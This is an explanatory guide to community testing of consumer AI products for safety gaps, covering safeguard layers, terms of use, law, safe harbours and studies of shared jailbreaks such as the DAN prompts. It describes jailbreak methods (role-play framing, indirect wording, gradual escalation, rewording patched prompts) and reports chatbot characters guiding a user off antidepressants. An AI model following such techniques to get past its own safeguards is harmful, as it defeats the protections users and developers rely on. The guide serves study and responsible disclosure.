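# How users test consumer AI products for safety gaps, report them and decide what to publish

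## What counts as a safety gap in a consumer AI product

A consumer AI product is an AI service that a company sells or gives to the general public, such as a chatbot, companion app, story app or image generator. The company publishes rules about what the product may produce and tries to enforce them with safeguards, including model training, filters and account bans. A safety gap is a repeatable way in which the product produces or lets through content that its own rules forbid. Community testers, users who probe the safeguards without being hired or invited by the developer, often find these gaps. Sometimes a user finds one by accident, when an ordinary request leads to forbidden content.

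Many gaps are jailbreaks, inputs that make a model produce content its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) challenged outside researchers to find one by writing a single prompt that would get the model to answer all ten of the contest's biology and chemistry questions.

A case from June 2026 shows that a jailbreak may require only a small change to an existing prompt. Mindgard, a British AI security company, changed a prompt that people were sharing online for its funny results. ChatGPT then produced sexualised images and scenes of graphic violence, according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished.

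### One request and the layers it passes

Suppose a story app for families bans swearing, and a user asks a pirate captain they created in it to tell a rival exactly what he thinks of him. Several safeguards are meant to keep swear words out of the reply, and each can fail in its own way.

The first safeguard is the model's own training. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company's safety staff work with the teams that train its chatbot, Claude, so that it learns to decline harmful requests and to tell a sensitive topic from an attempt to do harm. A well-trained model writing a pirate story would have the captain use a harmless insult, such as calling his rival a barnacle. Training gives a model a strong tendency to behave this way but doesn't guarantee it, and writing in a pirate's voice makes a harsher insult more likely. *Benchmarking and Understanding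 Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026) notes that role-play is a well-documented way of getting past a model's refusals. It adds that many character apps run on models that the operator has tuned further to stay in character and talk more freely, and that this tuning may undermine the original model's refusals.

Filters are separate checks that run around the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes one arrangement. A language model checks the request against policy before the image generator receives it. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about content rules, checks any text and pictures going into the generator, and then the finished image before the user sees it. Anthropic runs classifiers (models that sort text into allowed and forbidden) alongside the conversation. When one is triggered, the system can add instructions that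 steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply.

In the story app, the user's request passes the input filter because it contains no swear word. The output filter checks the captain's speech against a list of banned words, but his eighteenth-century oath isn't on it. The same list may well block an innocent sentence about the poop deck. Filters make both kinds of error, and a developer who tightens one to catch more oaths will usually block more innocent sentences too.

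OpenAI has published figures on how often its image filters miss. It wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and ran them through the whole system. With one of the product's two models, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a harmless picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% put a forbidden image in front of the user. The previous version's figure was 1.64%, though the difference is not statistically significant. The layers also share the work very unevenly. On sexual prompts the blocking stage stopped 89.1%, while on hateful ones 87.7% simply came out as harmless pictures. These are the company's own measurements, with automated labels, on a fixed list of deliberately hard prompts, so they give no rate for ordinary use. Nor do they capture a person who reads the refusal, rewords the request and tries again. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for a successor,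 ChatGPT Images 2.6.)

If the user now publishes the captain for others to talk to, the platform's review of published characters also applies. This review is limited because a reviewer, human or automatic, sees the character's profile but not the conversations that will follow, and the captain's name and greeting contain nothing objectionable. Even the profile check can be weak. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of the character platform Character.AI, confirmed that a basic keyword filter screens what creators type in, but its researchers still found a public chatbot with the word "pedophile" in its description and reported it to the company.

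Review can also go out of date. OpenAI reviews plugins, the add-ons that users and companies build for ChatGPT, before it lists them in its directory. But later changes to a plugin's outside server take effect automatically, and eligible updates go live after automated checks alone. Plugins are replacing custom GPTs, the assistants that users build in ChatGPT. Personal accounts can no longer publish new custom GPTs to the GPT Store, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting GPTs*. In a passage on business workspaces, OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs.

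The last layer is enforcement against the user's account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists measures ranging from a warning to limits on sharing to loss of the account, and users can appeal by email. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and also tries to block fraudulent sign-ups. Account enforcement depends on somebody or something noticing a violation, so if no filter caught the captain's oath and no reader complained, there is no pattern to investigate. A banned user may also come back under another name. OpenAI treats ban evasion as a flaw in its own right, and people can report it to the Safety Bug Bounty, a programme OpenAI opened in March 2026 that pays for reports of safety problems.

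All of this wrapping belongs to the product rather than the model inside it, which affects what a finding proves. When the British fact-checkers at Full Fact tested several companies' models for misinformation, OpenAI objected that they had used the API, the interface for software developers, and so had not tested the typical ChatGPT experience. The objection is self-serving but correct on that narrow point. Results may also depend on the type of account. Character.AI gives users under 18 a separate, more restricted model, according to the guidelines archived in ConductAtlas' *Character.AI Community Guidelines*, so a captain character that swears when talking to an adult may not swear when talking to a teenager.

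### The two parts of user-created content

User-created content is anything people make on or with the product: characters, custom assistants, story scenarios, prompts, images, and posts about them. It can be involved in a safety gap in two ways.

A character or scenario can expose a safety gap by putting the model in a situation its developer may never have tried, and users build far more of these than any company could test. Wei and colleagues put 5,000 questions to characters on each of 16 popular platforms, once to the 100 most popular characters and once to 100 others chosen at random. On average, 65.1% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ordinary language models. The rate varied with the character's personality, occupation and relationship to the user.

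The 65.1% figure is good evidence that characters weaken a model's refusals, but poor evidence of how many safety gaps, in the strict sense, these platforms have. The questions were the harder, "attack-enhanced" part of an existing test set, and an automated judge marked the answers against one general standard of safety. Some of the platforms permit adult content, and the researchers corrected for that in one of the 16 categories, but they did not otherwise measure answers against each platform's own rules.

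Users can also spread a gap to others. A post on Reddit, Discord or X can show a prompt to thousands of people who would not have found it themselves, as happened with the jailbreak prompts that early ChatGPT users shared. On a character platform, a gap may spread without a post. Character.AI makes a new chatbot public unless its creator chooses otherwise, so other users can encounter the gap just by starting a chat with the character that exposed it.

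### What a safety gap is not

People who write about these problems use several overlapping terms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines four of them. The right-hand column applies these definitions to the story app.

| Term | Definition in Longpre and colleagues | In the story app |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system | The captain swears when a user asks him to insult a rival |
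| Hazard | A set of conditions that may lead to an incident; a safety engineer's word | The same behaviour, in an app that young children use |
| Vulnerability | The same wording as for a hazard; a security professional's word for threats to software | A coding error lets one user read another's private stories |
| Incident | A real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations | The captain swears at a seven-year-old |

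A safety gap is a repeatable flaw that concerns content and violates the company's own policy. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" differ only in who uses the word, so the choice between them matters little. The one exception is that "vulnerability" creates expectations, drawn from software, that a safety gap does not meet.

A software flaw is usually a piece of code that does something it shouldn't, and an engineer can find and fix it. When the captain swears, the model is producing likely text, as it always does, and no code is broken. The same request may also produce the bad output only on the third attempt, which is why Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, want reports to state how often it appears. Each company also sets its own rules. Reading a stranger's private files is a breach almost everywhere, but a sex scene is a breach on one character platform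 and the main attraction of another.

Developers' reporting programmes reflect the difference. Longpre and colleagues found that Google's programme for AI vulnerabilities sends content violations to other channels. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Bug Bounty, it put jailbreaks out of scope and gave rude language as an example of what it would not pay for. The swearing captain would therefore earn no reward from OpenAI, but it is still a safety gap, because the definition does not depend on how serious a finding is.

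A safety gap is a way for something to go wrong, and an incident begins when somebody has suffered from it. Longpre and colleagues include policy violations in their definition of an incident, so, read literally, a tester who gets one forbidden image in private has already caused one. However, their own form includes a question about whether the flaw has caused harm to people, rights, property or infrastructure. The narrower reading, in which an incident requires harm, is more useful.

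A rule that the user merely dislikes is not a safety gap. Somebody who finds the swearing ban silly disagrees with the policy. Somebody whose harmless work the filter blocks has a stronger complaint, but has still not found a safety gap, because nothing forbidden got through. In *False-flag of GPT and unfair removal of GPT from GPT store*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the builder of an investment assistant complained that OpenAI had barred it from the store for possibly promoting violence or hatred. The builder said this happened right after an edit stating that the assistant did not offer backtesting (trying out a strategy on past prices). Nobody seems to have checked the account, but if it is accurate, the remedy was an appeal, which the builder filed.

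The definition is weak in the reverse case, where the rules allow something that a user finds appalling. If only the company's rules count, a company can eliminate its safety gaps by deleting rules. The word "implicit" in the definition of a flaw helps a little, because a company that markets an app to children has arguably promised that the app won't swear, whatever its terms say. The law also applies regardless of the company's rules, above all to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Beyond that, a permissive product may do great harm while having few gaps, and a person who objects to it needs to argue about the policy.

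### Coordinated disclosure, and why it fits badly

Software security has a settled routine for getting a problem fixed before attackers learn of it. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled such cases since 1988, calls it coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the problem privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator if necessary, and agrees to an embargo on publishing while the vendor checks the report, ranks it against others and prepares a fix. The problem and its remedy then become public together. The people who run the software install the fix after that, according to CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. The aim, in CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell*, is to let defenders act without giving attackers an advantage. The length of the embargo is negotiable. Security agencies from four countries warned in July 2026 that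 long embargoes "do not necessarily reduce risk", as TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox* reported.

An embargo that lasts until a gap is fixed has no obvious end when the gap is in content moderation, because fixes usually make failures rarer without eliminating them. A developer can retrain the model or add a filter to catch a family of phrasings, but users can try others. After the BBC contacted OpenAI about Mindgard's prompt, the company said it had introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The researchers replied that small changes could still mislead the system, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). This is their own claim about a single case, but it is consistent with OpenAI's figures, in which about one in a hundred hard prompts gets past every layer of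 safeguards.

The other strain is that anyone who can type can use the method. Exploiting a software bug often takes some skill, or at least someone else's tool. A jailbreak takes only a written prompt, and a sufficiently exact description of that prompt may work as well as the original. Publication also helps defenders less, because a chatbot's users have no patch to install and can only wait for the company to act. Other companies may need the warning, since flaws often transfer between similar systems, but Longpre and Appel caution that this transfer also raises the risk of reporting a flaw before a remedy exists. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that in July 2026, about a month after OpenAI had acted against Mindgard's prompt, the researchers found that it also worked on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

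## What to settle before testing: terms of use, law and other people

The terms that users accept when they open an account with a consumer AI product usually prohibit testing it for safety gaps, even with good intentions. Before starting, a tester therefore has to decide whether to ask the company for permission, test without it, or report only problems already found by accident.

### What the terms forbid

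OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November 2026, ban "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" in the same list as terrorism and weapons development. For individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) also ban bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations" and extracting output automatically. The ban on automatic extraction would probably cover a tester whose script sends the pirate captain the same request a hundred times and saves the replies. OpenAI can suspend or delete an account for a breach, or if it decides that somebody's use could cause risk or harm. It also keeps the right to enforce rules it has not enforced so far, so the fact that some people post jailbreaks openly and keep their accounts does not show that OpenAI permits them.

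Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to intentionally bypass guardrails, for example by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". A user who gets forbidden content by chance has not broken this clause, and Anthropic asks users to report harmful output. Running into a filter is not by itself a violation either. But checking that a gap is repeatable means producing it again on purpose, which can break the clause. Anthropic may then warn the user, or slow, limit, suspend or end their access.

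Anthropic's rules also apply to people who use other companies' products built on Claude. If the family story app runs on Claude, someone testing the captain has both Anthropic's rules and the app's to read. Anthropic also forbids using Claude to get around another service's guardrails, so a tester who asks Claude to write a jailbreak for a rival's chatbot can lose their accounts on both services.

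Character.AI's guidelines, as ConductAtlas captured them in May 2026, prohibit attempts to "bypass security and safety systems" or "create rule-breaking content". The company may remove content, issue warnings or suspend accounts, and in serious cases may ban users permanently or go to the police. ConductAtlas has since withdrawn these clauses from its published analysis, so testers should check the wording on Character.AI's own site.

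The safest course is to get an invitation. OpenAI invites testing through its Safety Bug Bounty, within the program's stated scope, and Anthropic's wording allows a tester to ask. But the company may refuse or never answer, and a tester who then goes ahead can hardly claim not to have known the rule. Someone who found the gap by accident can also report that one conversation and let the company try to reproduce it. The report will be weaker because it can't show how often the gap appears, but the tester will not have bypassed anything on purpose.

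A community tester who goes ahead without permission mostly risks losing their account. That may not matter much to someone who opened one last week to try an image generator. Someone with three years of stories on a companion app, or a paid subscription they need for work, has a good deal to lose and should save what they want to keep before they start.

### Legal exposure

Breaking a company's terms is mainly a matter between the user and the company. OpenAI's terms require private arbitration for most disputes, but either side may still ask a court to stop unauthorised use or abuse of the service. Statutes are a separate risk, and it is unclear how far they apply to someone who only types prompts.

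The main American computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed one's authorisation. A user who jailbreaks a product when its terms forbid testing might count as exceeding their authorisation, even though they log in with their own password and type into the box provided, which most people wouldn't call a break-in. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a memo to the US Congress, lists the Act among the laws under which AI researchers may still face liability.

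In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. Its definition covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability". Coaxing the oath out of the captain gives nobody access to private files and crashes no server, so a prosecutor could reasonably conclude that it was not security research. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, welcomed the department's language but said that "it doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other companies, had asked the department for further guidance on AI. The department's promise also covers only federal prosecutions. It does not prevent a company from suing, and it does not bind prosecutors in other countries.

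Copyright law may also restrict testing. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and researchers feared that a model's safeguards might count as such a measure. The US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. Klyman and colleagues requested one for research on the safety and trustworthiness of AI, with support from the Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner. In October 2024 the Office declined to recommend it, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. The memo similarly concedes that an exemption alone would not be enough.

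Lost accounts are better documented than lawsuits against testers. The memo mentions "implicitly threatening" bans and possible legal action, but it names no tester whom a company has sued. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers fear losing access and that this "has happened in many companies and cases", though he gave no details there. A lawsuit seems unlikely for someone who gets a story app to swear. The risk grows when the tester automates the work, touches other people's data or asks for content that is illegal in itself, so it makes sense to talk to a lawyer in one's own country before doing any of these.

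### The case for a safe harbour

Longpre and others have argued since 2024 that companies should offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and within stated rules. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for one. Klyman and colleagues point out that the leading AI companies had already promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, some of them paid for reports of security bugs, but few offered concrete protection for safety research, and the companies' terms still prohibited it.

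Much of the argument concerns who stops testing when it puts their account at risk. According to the memo, labs with direct connections to the companies they assess do much of the published research. Thousands of researchers have no such connections and may be unwilling to take the risk. In his talk, Longpre added that people are also deterred by the fear of hurting their chances of a job at the company. If he is right, companies hear too much from people they have picked, relative to everyone else. The memo is about academics, but the point applies even more to a teenager's parent or a keen user of companion apps, who has no university lawyer and may know the product better than a professor does.

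The March 2025 paper that Longpre and Appel summarise turned the idea into terms a company could adopt. The company publishes rules of engagement for testers and commits to taking no legal action against a tester unless it has evidence that they broke those rules. The company therefore has to point to a broken rule, and the tester does not have to prove good intentions. The paper supplies legal wording for this. It also warns that companies' existing bans on "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection" can deter testers when interpreted broadly. Cohen and Sherrets explain in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne co-authored the paper. HackerOne sells programmes of the kind the paper recommends, which is a reason for some caution about its enthusiasm but not for dismissing the argument.

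Supporters describe the proposal differently. Longpre calls it a voluntary commitment, while Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director at the Knight First Amendment Institute, says the paper seeks protection "by requiring system providers to offer safe harbors". The difference matters because several companies had indicated, according to Klyman and colleagues, that they would not change their practices until a government compelled them.

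A company has a real reason to hesitate, because anyone who wants forbidden images can claim to be testing for them, and an honest tester and an abuser may type exactly the same words. Klyman and colleagues answer that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks", because hostile states will find the flaws anyway and because a safe harbour protects only research that follows strict rules. The quoted claim is too strong, since every successful test produces some forbidden content. A hostile state's ability to find a jailbreak also doesn't show that every bored user would have found it.

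The second half is better, provided that the company applies the rules afterwards. A tester who has made a few attempts, stopped and sent in a report looks different from someone who has generated four hundred pictures and told nobody. A company can also promise not to sue while keeping the right to pause an account until it has read the report. A few abusers will still try to send a token report as cover, and a company that offers a safe harbour has to accept that.

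### Protections that exist now

The most concrete protection available is HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard text that companies can adopt. HackerOne (2026) launched it in January as a companion to its 2022 safe harbour for security research. A company that adopts the statement promises three things to people who test its AI system in good faith and report what they find. It exempts them, "on a limited basis", from terms that would interfere with the research. It will not sue them or report them, even for bypassing technical protections. If somebody else sues them, it will on request take steps to make known that the research was in good faith.

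The older text would probably not have covered testing the pirate captain. Like the Justice Department's policy, it protects people who look for "a security flaw or vulnerability". The new text protects testing for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which includes a captain swearing in a children's app. HackerOne also lists "safety bypasses" among the things the new text covers.

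HackerOne turns on the security safe harbour by default for every new programme, but a company has to opt in to the AI one. A tester who sees a safe harbour badge on a company's page should check which of the two it stands for. Anthropic's usage policy also treats security testing and jailbreaking differently. Its section on computer systems exempts work within an authorised bug bounty, but its clause on jailbreaking has no such general exception and requires Anthropic's authorisation.

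Even where a company has adopted the AI text, a community tester can easily run into the limits of its protection. The text covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If a companion app adopts it but rents its model from a larger developer, that developer has promised nothing. The text does not widen the scope of the company's reporting programme, so a tester can be safe from a lawsuit and still have nowhere to send a report about swearing. It contains no express promise to leave the tester's account open, although the exemption from the terms ought to remove the usual reason for closing it. To meet the definition of good faith, the tester must work in a way designed to avoid harm to anybody and must use the findings mainly to make the system or its users safer. A tester who withholds a finding until the company pays may not meet that definition.

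HackerOne also advises companies not to decide alone whether someone who relied on the promise acted in good faith, and not to withdraw the protection afterwards because of a disagreement. The short text that companies adopt does not include this advice.

The biggest developers mostly make their own arrangements for outside testing. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI selects outside testers from applicants and commissions their work. Anthropic has a disclosure policy for people who look for vulnerabilities in its information systems, and the company expects them to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a problem exists. Neither approach helps a user who has noticed something odd in a chat.

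Testers of consumer apps can rely on little in European rules. The European Commission has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, but signing it is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as guidance on how frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, should test and secure them. A small company that builds a story app on someone else's model is not a frontier developer, so a tester can't assume it has promised anything under the code.

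### Child sexual abuse material

Community testers should never test whether a product will produce CSAM, even under a safe harbour, because a company can waive its own terms but not the criminal law. A tester's purpose matters with most content, but it may not matter here. In many countries it is an offence to make or possess the material, and the law either ignores the reason or allows a narrow defence that the accused has to prove.

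With this material, a careful tester's usual steps make matters worse. Saving the image or taking a screenshot may be possession, and sending it in a report may be distribution, whoever receives it. Repeating the prompt to check whether the result was a fluke creates more of the material.

Calling the material fiction does not make it permissible either. Anthropic prohibits sexualising minors "including in fictional settings or via roleplay with the model", and counts everyone under 18 as a minor whatever the local law. OpenAI's ban applies whether or not AI was used to make any of the material. Both companies report what they detect. OpenAI sends apparent cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, and may well do so before anyone at the company has read a tester's explanation.

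If such material appears unprompted, the tester should stop at once, without reloading, copying or forwarding anything. To report it to the company and a national hotline, the tester needs only a written note of the product, the date and time, the account and, in general terms, what happened. The hotline or a lawyer can advise on anything the device has already stored.

Some weaknesses in this area are visible without generating anything. For example, researchers only had to read a Character.AI chatbot's description to report it for the word "pedophile". A tester can also check a related rule that involves nothing sexual. Suppose the story app doesn't allow child characters to drink alcohol, and the pirate ship has a twelve-year-old cabin boy. If the app writes a scene in which he drinks rum, it has probably lost track of his age or never used it. That is worth reporting in itself. It also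 suggests, but doesn't prove, that other protections that depend on a character's age may fail, and the tester should leave testing those to people with the legal authority to do it.

### Sexual or degrading images of real people

A sexual image of a real person made without their consent harms that person, whatever the tester's motives. If the test succeeds, it creates such an image, and copies may end up on the company's servers, on the tester's computer and in the report, where strangers will look at it to judge how bad it is. The person shown may learn of it only if it leaks.

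Anthropic's rules also forbid creating such images, as well as tools designed to produce them. OpenAI bans non-consensual intimate content and, separately, any use of a person's likeness without consent that could confuse people about what is authentic. The same problem arises in text on character platforms when a user builds a chatbot of a classmate or former partner. JanitorAI, one such platform, removes characters clearly modelled on a real private person, even if the creator has slightly changed the name, added a disclaimer or presented the character as fiction. A tester's "for safety research only" label in the character's profile would count as a disclaimer, so it would not exempt the character from removal.

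Testers can learn something without harming anyone, though each method loses some accuracy. Using an invented person harms nobody, but a filter that looks for known faces won't recognise the face, so the result shows little about how the product treats real people. A consenting adult is a better subject. The consent has to cover the kind of picture, how it will be stored and who at the company will see it, and the person should be able to withdraw it before the report goes out. The tester can also choose a milder breach. If the product's rules forbid any altered photograph of a private person, asking for a picture of a willing friend in a dunce's cap tests that rule just as well as asking for a nude one. It reveals less about the separate filter for sexual images, and a tester should accept that gap.

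A politician or a singer has no more agreed to be undressed than a neighbour has, and an image of someone famous is more likely to spread. The temptation to test with public figures is still stronger, because everyone would recognise the result and a newspaper might print the story.

### Accounts, characters and the tester's own limits

A separate account for testing keeps private conversations out of the record, and the tester may lose less if it is banned. It also gives cleaner results where a product adapts to stored information about the user. Most of the objections concern how the tester sets it up. OpenAI requires accurate registration details, so registering under a false name breaches its terms. Anthropic forbids people to create several accounts in order to avoid detection or get round guardrails, or to return through another account after a ban. One extra account in the tester's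 real name, where the product allows it, is fairly easy to defend, but several under invented names look like the behaviour that the companies are trying to catch. After a ban, the tester should appeal rather than open another account.

Posing as a minor is harder to judge. An adult who wants to test the separate model that Character.AI gives teenagers may see no other way to reach it. But this usually requires giving a false date of birth. If the conversation turns sexual, the tester is taking part in sexual roleplay about a child, which OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit and which may be a crime. A parent can avoid most of these problems by reporting what their own teenager has already come across. An adult who does pose as a minor should keep to harmless subjects such as swearing and leave the conversation at the first sexual remark.

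Test characters can also reach people who never agreed to take part. New chatbots on Character.AI are public by default, so a tester has to change that setting before sending the first message. A foul-mouthed captain left public may amuse some visitors but upset others, possibly including children. The tester should record the character's settings for the report, then delete the character or keep it private. Only a test of the platform's review of published characters requires a public one. A profile with a mild and obvious breach, such as a single banned word, is enough for that, and the tester can take it down within minutes of learning whether the platform accepted it.

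Testers also need to protect themselves. Measuring how often a gap appears can mean reading the same cruel output thirty times, and violent images tend to stay in the mind longer than the notes about them. It helps to set the number of attempts in advance, keep images small or blurred, work in daylight and tell somebody about the testing. Some people should avoid certain subjects altogether. For example, someone who has had an eating disorder doesn't have to test whether a companion app will encourage one.

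The best protection is often to choose milder material. Anthropic limits security researchers to doing only what is needed to prove that a problem exists, and that limit works just as well for content. If the captain will swear at a rival whenever the user phrases the request in a certain way, the tester has shown that the phrasing defeats the safeguard against swearing, and can report it without having the captain describe a torture scene.

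## How users find gaps with the characters, prompts and images they create

Many users come across a safety gap while trying to do something else. For example, a user writing a pirate story asks the captain to insult a rival. The app refuses, and the user finds the refusal silly and rewords the request. In other cases, the app produces something it should have blocked, as when a parent asks an image generator for a pirate scene for a birthday invitation and the image includes a severed hand on the deck.

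Chatbot users commonly try to get past refusals. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week in mid-2024. About 42% of those who answered the question said a chatbot had refused them something, and 28% had tried to get an output it had refused. By those figures, roughly two in three people who had been refused tried to get past the refusal.

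These are people's own recollections of attempts, successful or not, and some of the people wanted nothing forbidden. One respondent needed a gory scene for a book. Another was sure that the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly". Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" describes most of these attempts better than "jailbreaking".

A user who keeps going may vary the request until a version works and then post it. This can start a cycle in which other people alter the request, the developer blocks the version that has become popular, and variants that still work replace it. Many findings probably never get that far, because the user loses interest or tells nobody.

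### Varying the request

Users vary their requests in a few broad ways. Some use role and fiction, putting the request inside a story or giving the model a part to play so that the forbidden words seem to be someone else's. Every message on a character app already works this way, which is one reason people there find gaps without trying. Others use indirect wording, asking for the same content without naming it. Others use gradual escalation, starting with something the rules allow and moving in small steps, such as taking the captain from mild insults to swearing over thirty messages.

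Consumer Federation of America (2026) tested chatbot characters and found that their safeguards weakened over longer conversations. Two of the characters eventually supported the user in coming off antidepressants under the chatbot's supervision and wrote a personal schedule for doing so. A tester may have been steering those conversations, but a patient unhappy with their medication could get the same responses without planning to, just by continuing to talk.

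Image generators respond to the same kinds of variation, and the user can see immediately whether a picture breaks a rule. A small change to a prompt is sometimes enough to expose a gap, as when Mindgard altered a joke prompt that people were already sharing.

Finding gaps is mostly trial and error. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who deliberately provoked bad output from chatbots. One described a "trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two. Most of the non-professionals spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attempt. Few interviewees had a systematic way to record their prompts or the responses, though many thought they should. Without notes, someone who succeeds on the fortieth try may not be able to say which change produced the result.

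Knowledge of a subject can matter more than technique. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), researchers asked 20 people from stereotyped groups to try to get a language model to produce harmful stereotypes. In 45-minute sessions, they made 82 attempts, of which the researchers counted 52 as successes and 14 as ambiguous. The prompts averaged only 17 words, though a typical attempt took six or seven exchanges and the longest took 26. The participants presumably recognized politely worded stereotypes that an outsider might miss. They rated the effort high, and one asked to stop ten minutes early.

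### Sharing and patching: the "Do Anything Now" study

The fullest record of what happens after someone posts a working prompt is *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It covers 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023, ChatGPT's first year. The prompts came from 14 sources, including three Reddit forums, six Discord servers and three websites for sharing prompts. The researchers classed 1,405 of them, about 9%, as jailbreaks.

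The researchers identified jailbreaks mainly by the labels that posters had used, such as a "jailbreak" tag. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly. The 9% figure does not measure how often ordinary users write jailbreaks, because some of the sources existed to share them.

The study is named after the best-known jailbreak of the period, a prompt that told ChatGPT to play DAN, a character who could "do anything now" and didn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. Its use of fiction was fairly typical. When the researchers compared prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks were similar to ordinary prompts for games and stories. A filter that catches these jailbreaks will easily catch harmless fiction too, which helps explain why people writing it run into refusals.

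Amateurs did most of the sharing. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 79% did so only once, while 28 kept posting for more than 100 days. The most active account, on Discord, refined and posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and moved on to newer models as they came out.

Shen and colleagues also sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families of closely similar text, which they call "communities". More than 90% of the families were small. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in a small family over 42 days, while 24 accounts shared those in a larger family over 208 days. The researchers first saw a prompt from the original DAN family on Reddit in January 2023. Variants appeared on other forums and on Discord about a month later, and the family stopped spreading after October.

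Sharing a prompt widely exposes it to people who can improve it, but also to the developer. To avoid detection, some Discord users asked others not to repost certain prompts in public. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

To measure how well the jailbreaks worked, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 generate 390 questions in 13 areas that the company's policy then restricted, and checked them by hand. They asked each question five times with each of 55 jailbreaks from the largest families. GPT-3.5, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT, answered 69% of the time on average and almost always with the most effective jailbreak. GPT-4 was no better at refusing.

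The averages overstate the jailbreaks' effect on some kinds of question and understate it on others. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, largely because it readily gave legal opinions and wrote political campaign material that the policy disallowed. Jailbreaks lowered the answer rate for political campaigning, since the odd roles they imposed sometimes led the model to decline. Their effect is clearest for illegal activity, where the rate rose from 5% to 52%.

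Shen and colleagues ran the same jailbreaks on the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in November 2023. The average success rate fell to 10%, and the best jailbreak worked less than half the time. The new version refused even to add one and one when the question came after an old jailbreak. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreak prompts themselves.

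If so, it recognised them largely by their exact wording. Light changes to the wording raised the best jailbreak's success rate from 48% back up to 86%. Three unchanged prompts from smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time, which suggests that they lasted because they were less well known.

### What has changed since 2023

Those success rates don't describe today's products, because the models are old and developers have put more layers of protection around their successors. *PrompTrend* (2025), a later project that tracked jailbreaks in online communities, reported far lower rates of 2.8% for prompts from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The two projects tested different prompts on different models, so comparing them doesn't measure a decline, but the results fit the impression that copying a prompt from a forum now works much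 less often than it did.

The main places where users share jailbreaks have also changed more than once, so a developer who watches only one forum will miss many of them. Discord and Reddit supplied most of the jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection until August 2023, after which prompt-sharing websites supplied more than three-quarters. Jailbreak Chat, one of the early sites, had stopped updating by then. In *PrompTrend*, Discord was again the largest single source, and 43% of the jailbreaks appeared there first.

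*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) shows one popular prompt replacing another, but only in a simulation. The simulation uses votes on Jailbreak Chat to estimate what people would have tried each day, and it assumes that newcomers mostly choose whatever is popular. That assumption is plausible, but it partly determines the result.

In late 2023, Shen and colleagues noticed that users of newer websites had begun to package a jailbreak with a model and publish the two together for others to open and use. As with a public character on Character.AI, people no longer had to copy a prompt.

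### Who the testers are and why they do it

Inie and colleagues held their interviews within weeks of ChatGPT's release. They started with the people who posted most about breaking chatbots and asked each to suggest others. The group included professors, a penetration tester (someone who attacks computer systems to find their weaknesses), an artist, a game designer, students and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

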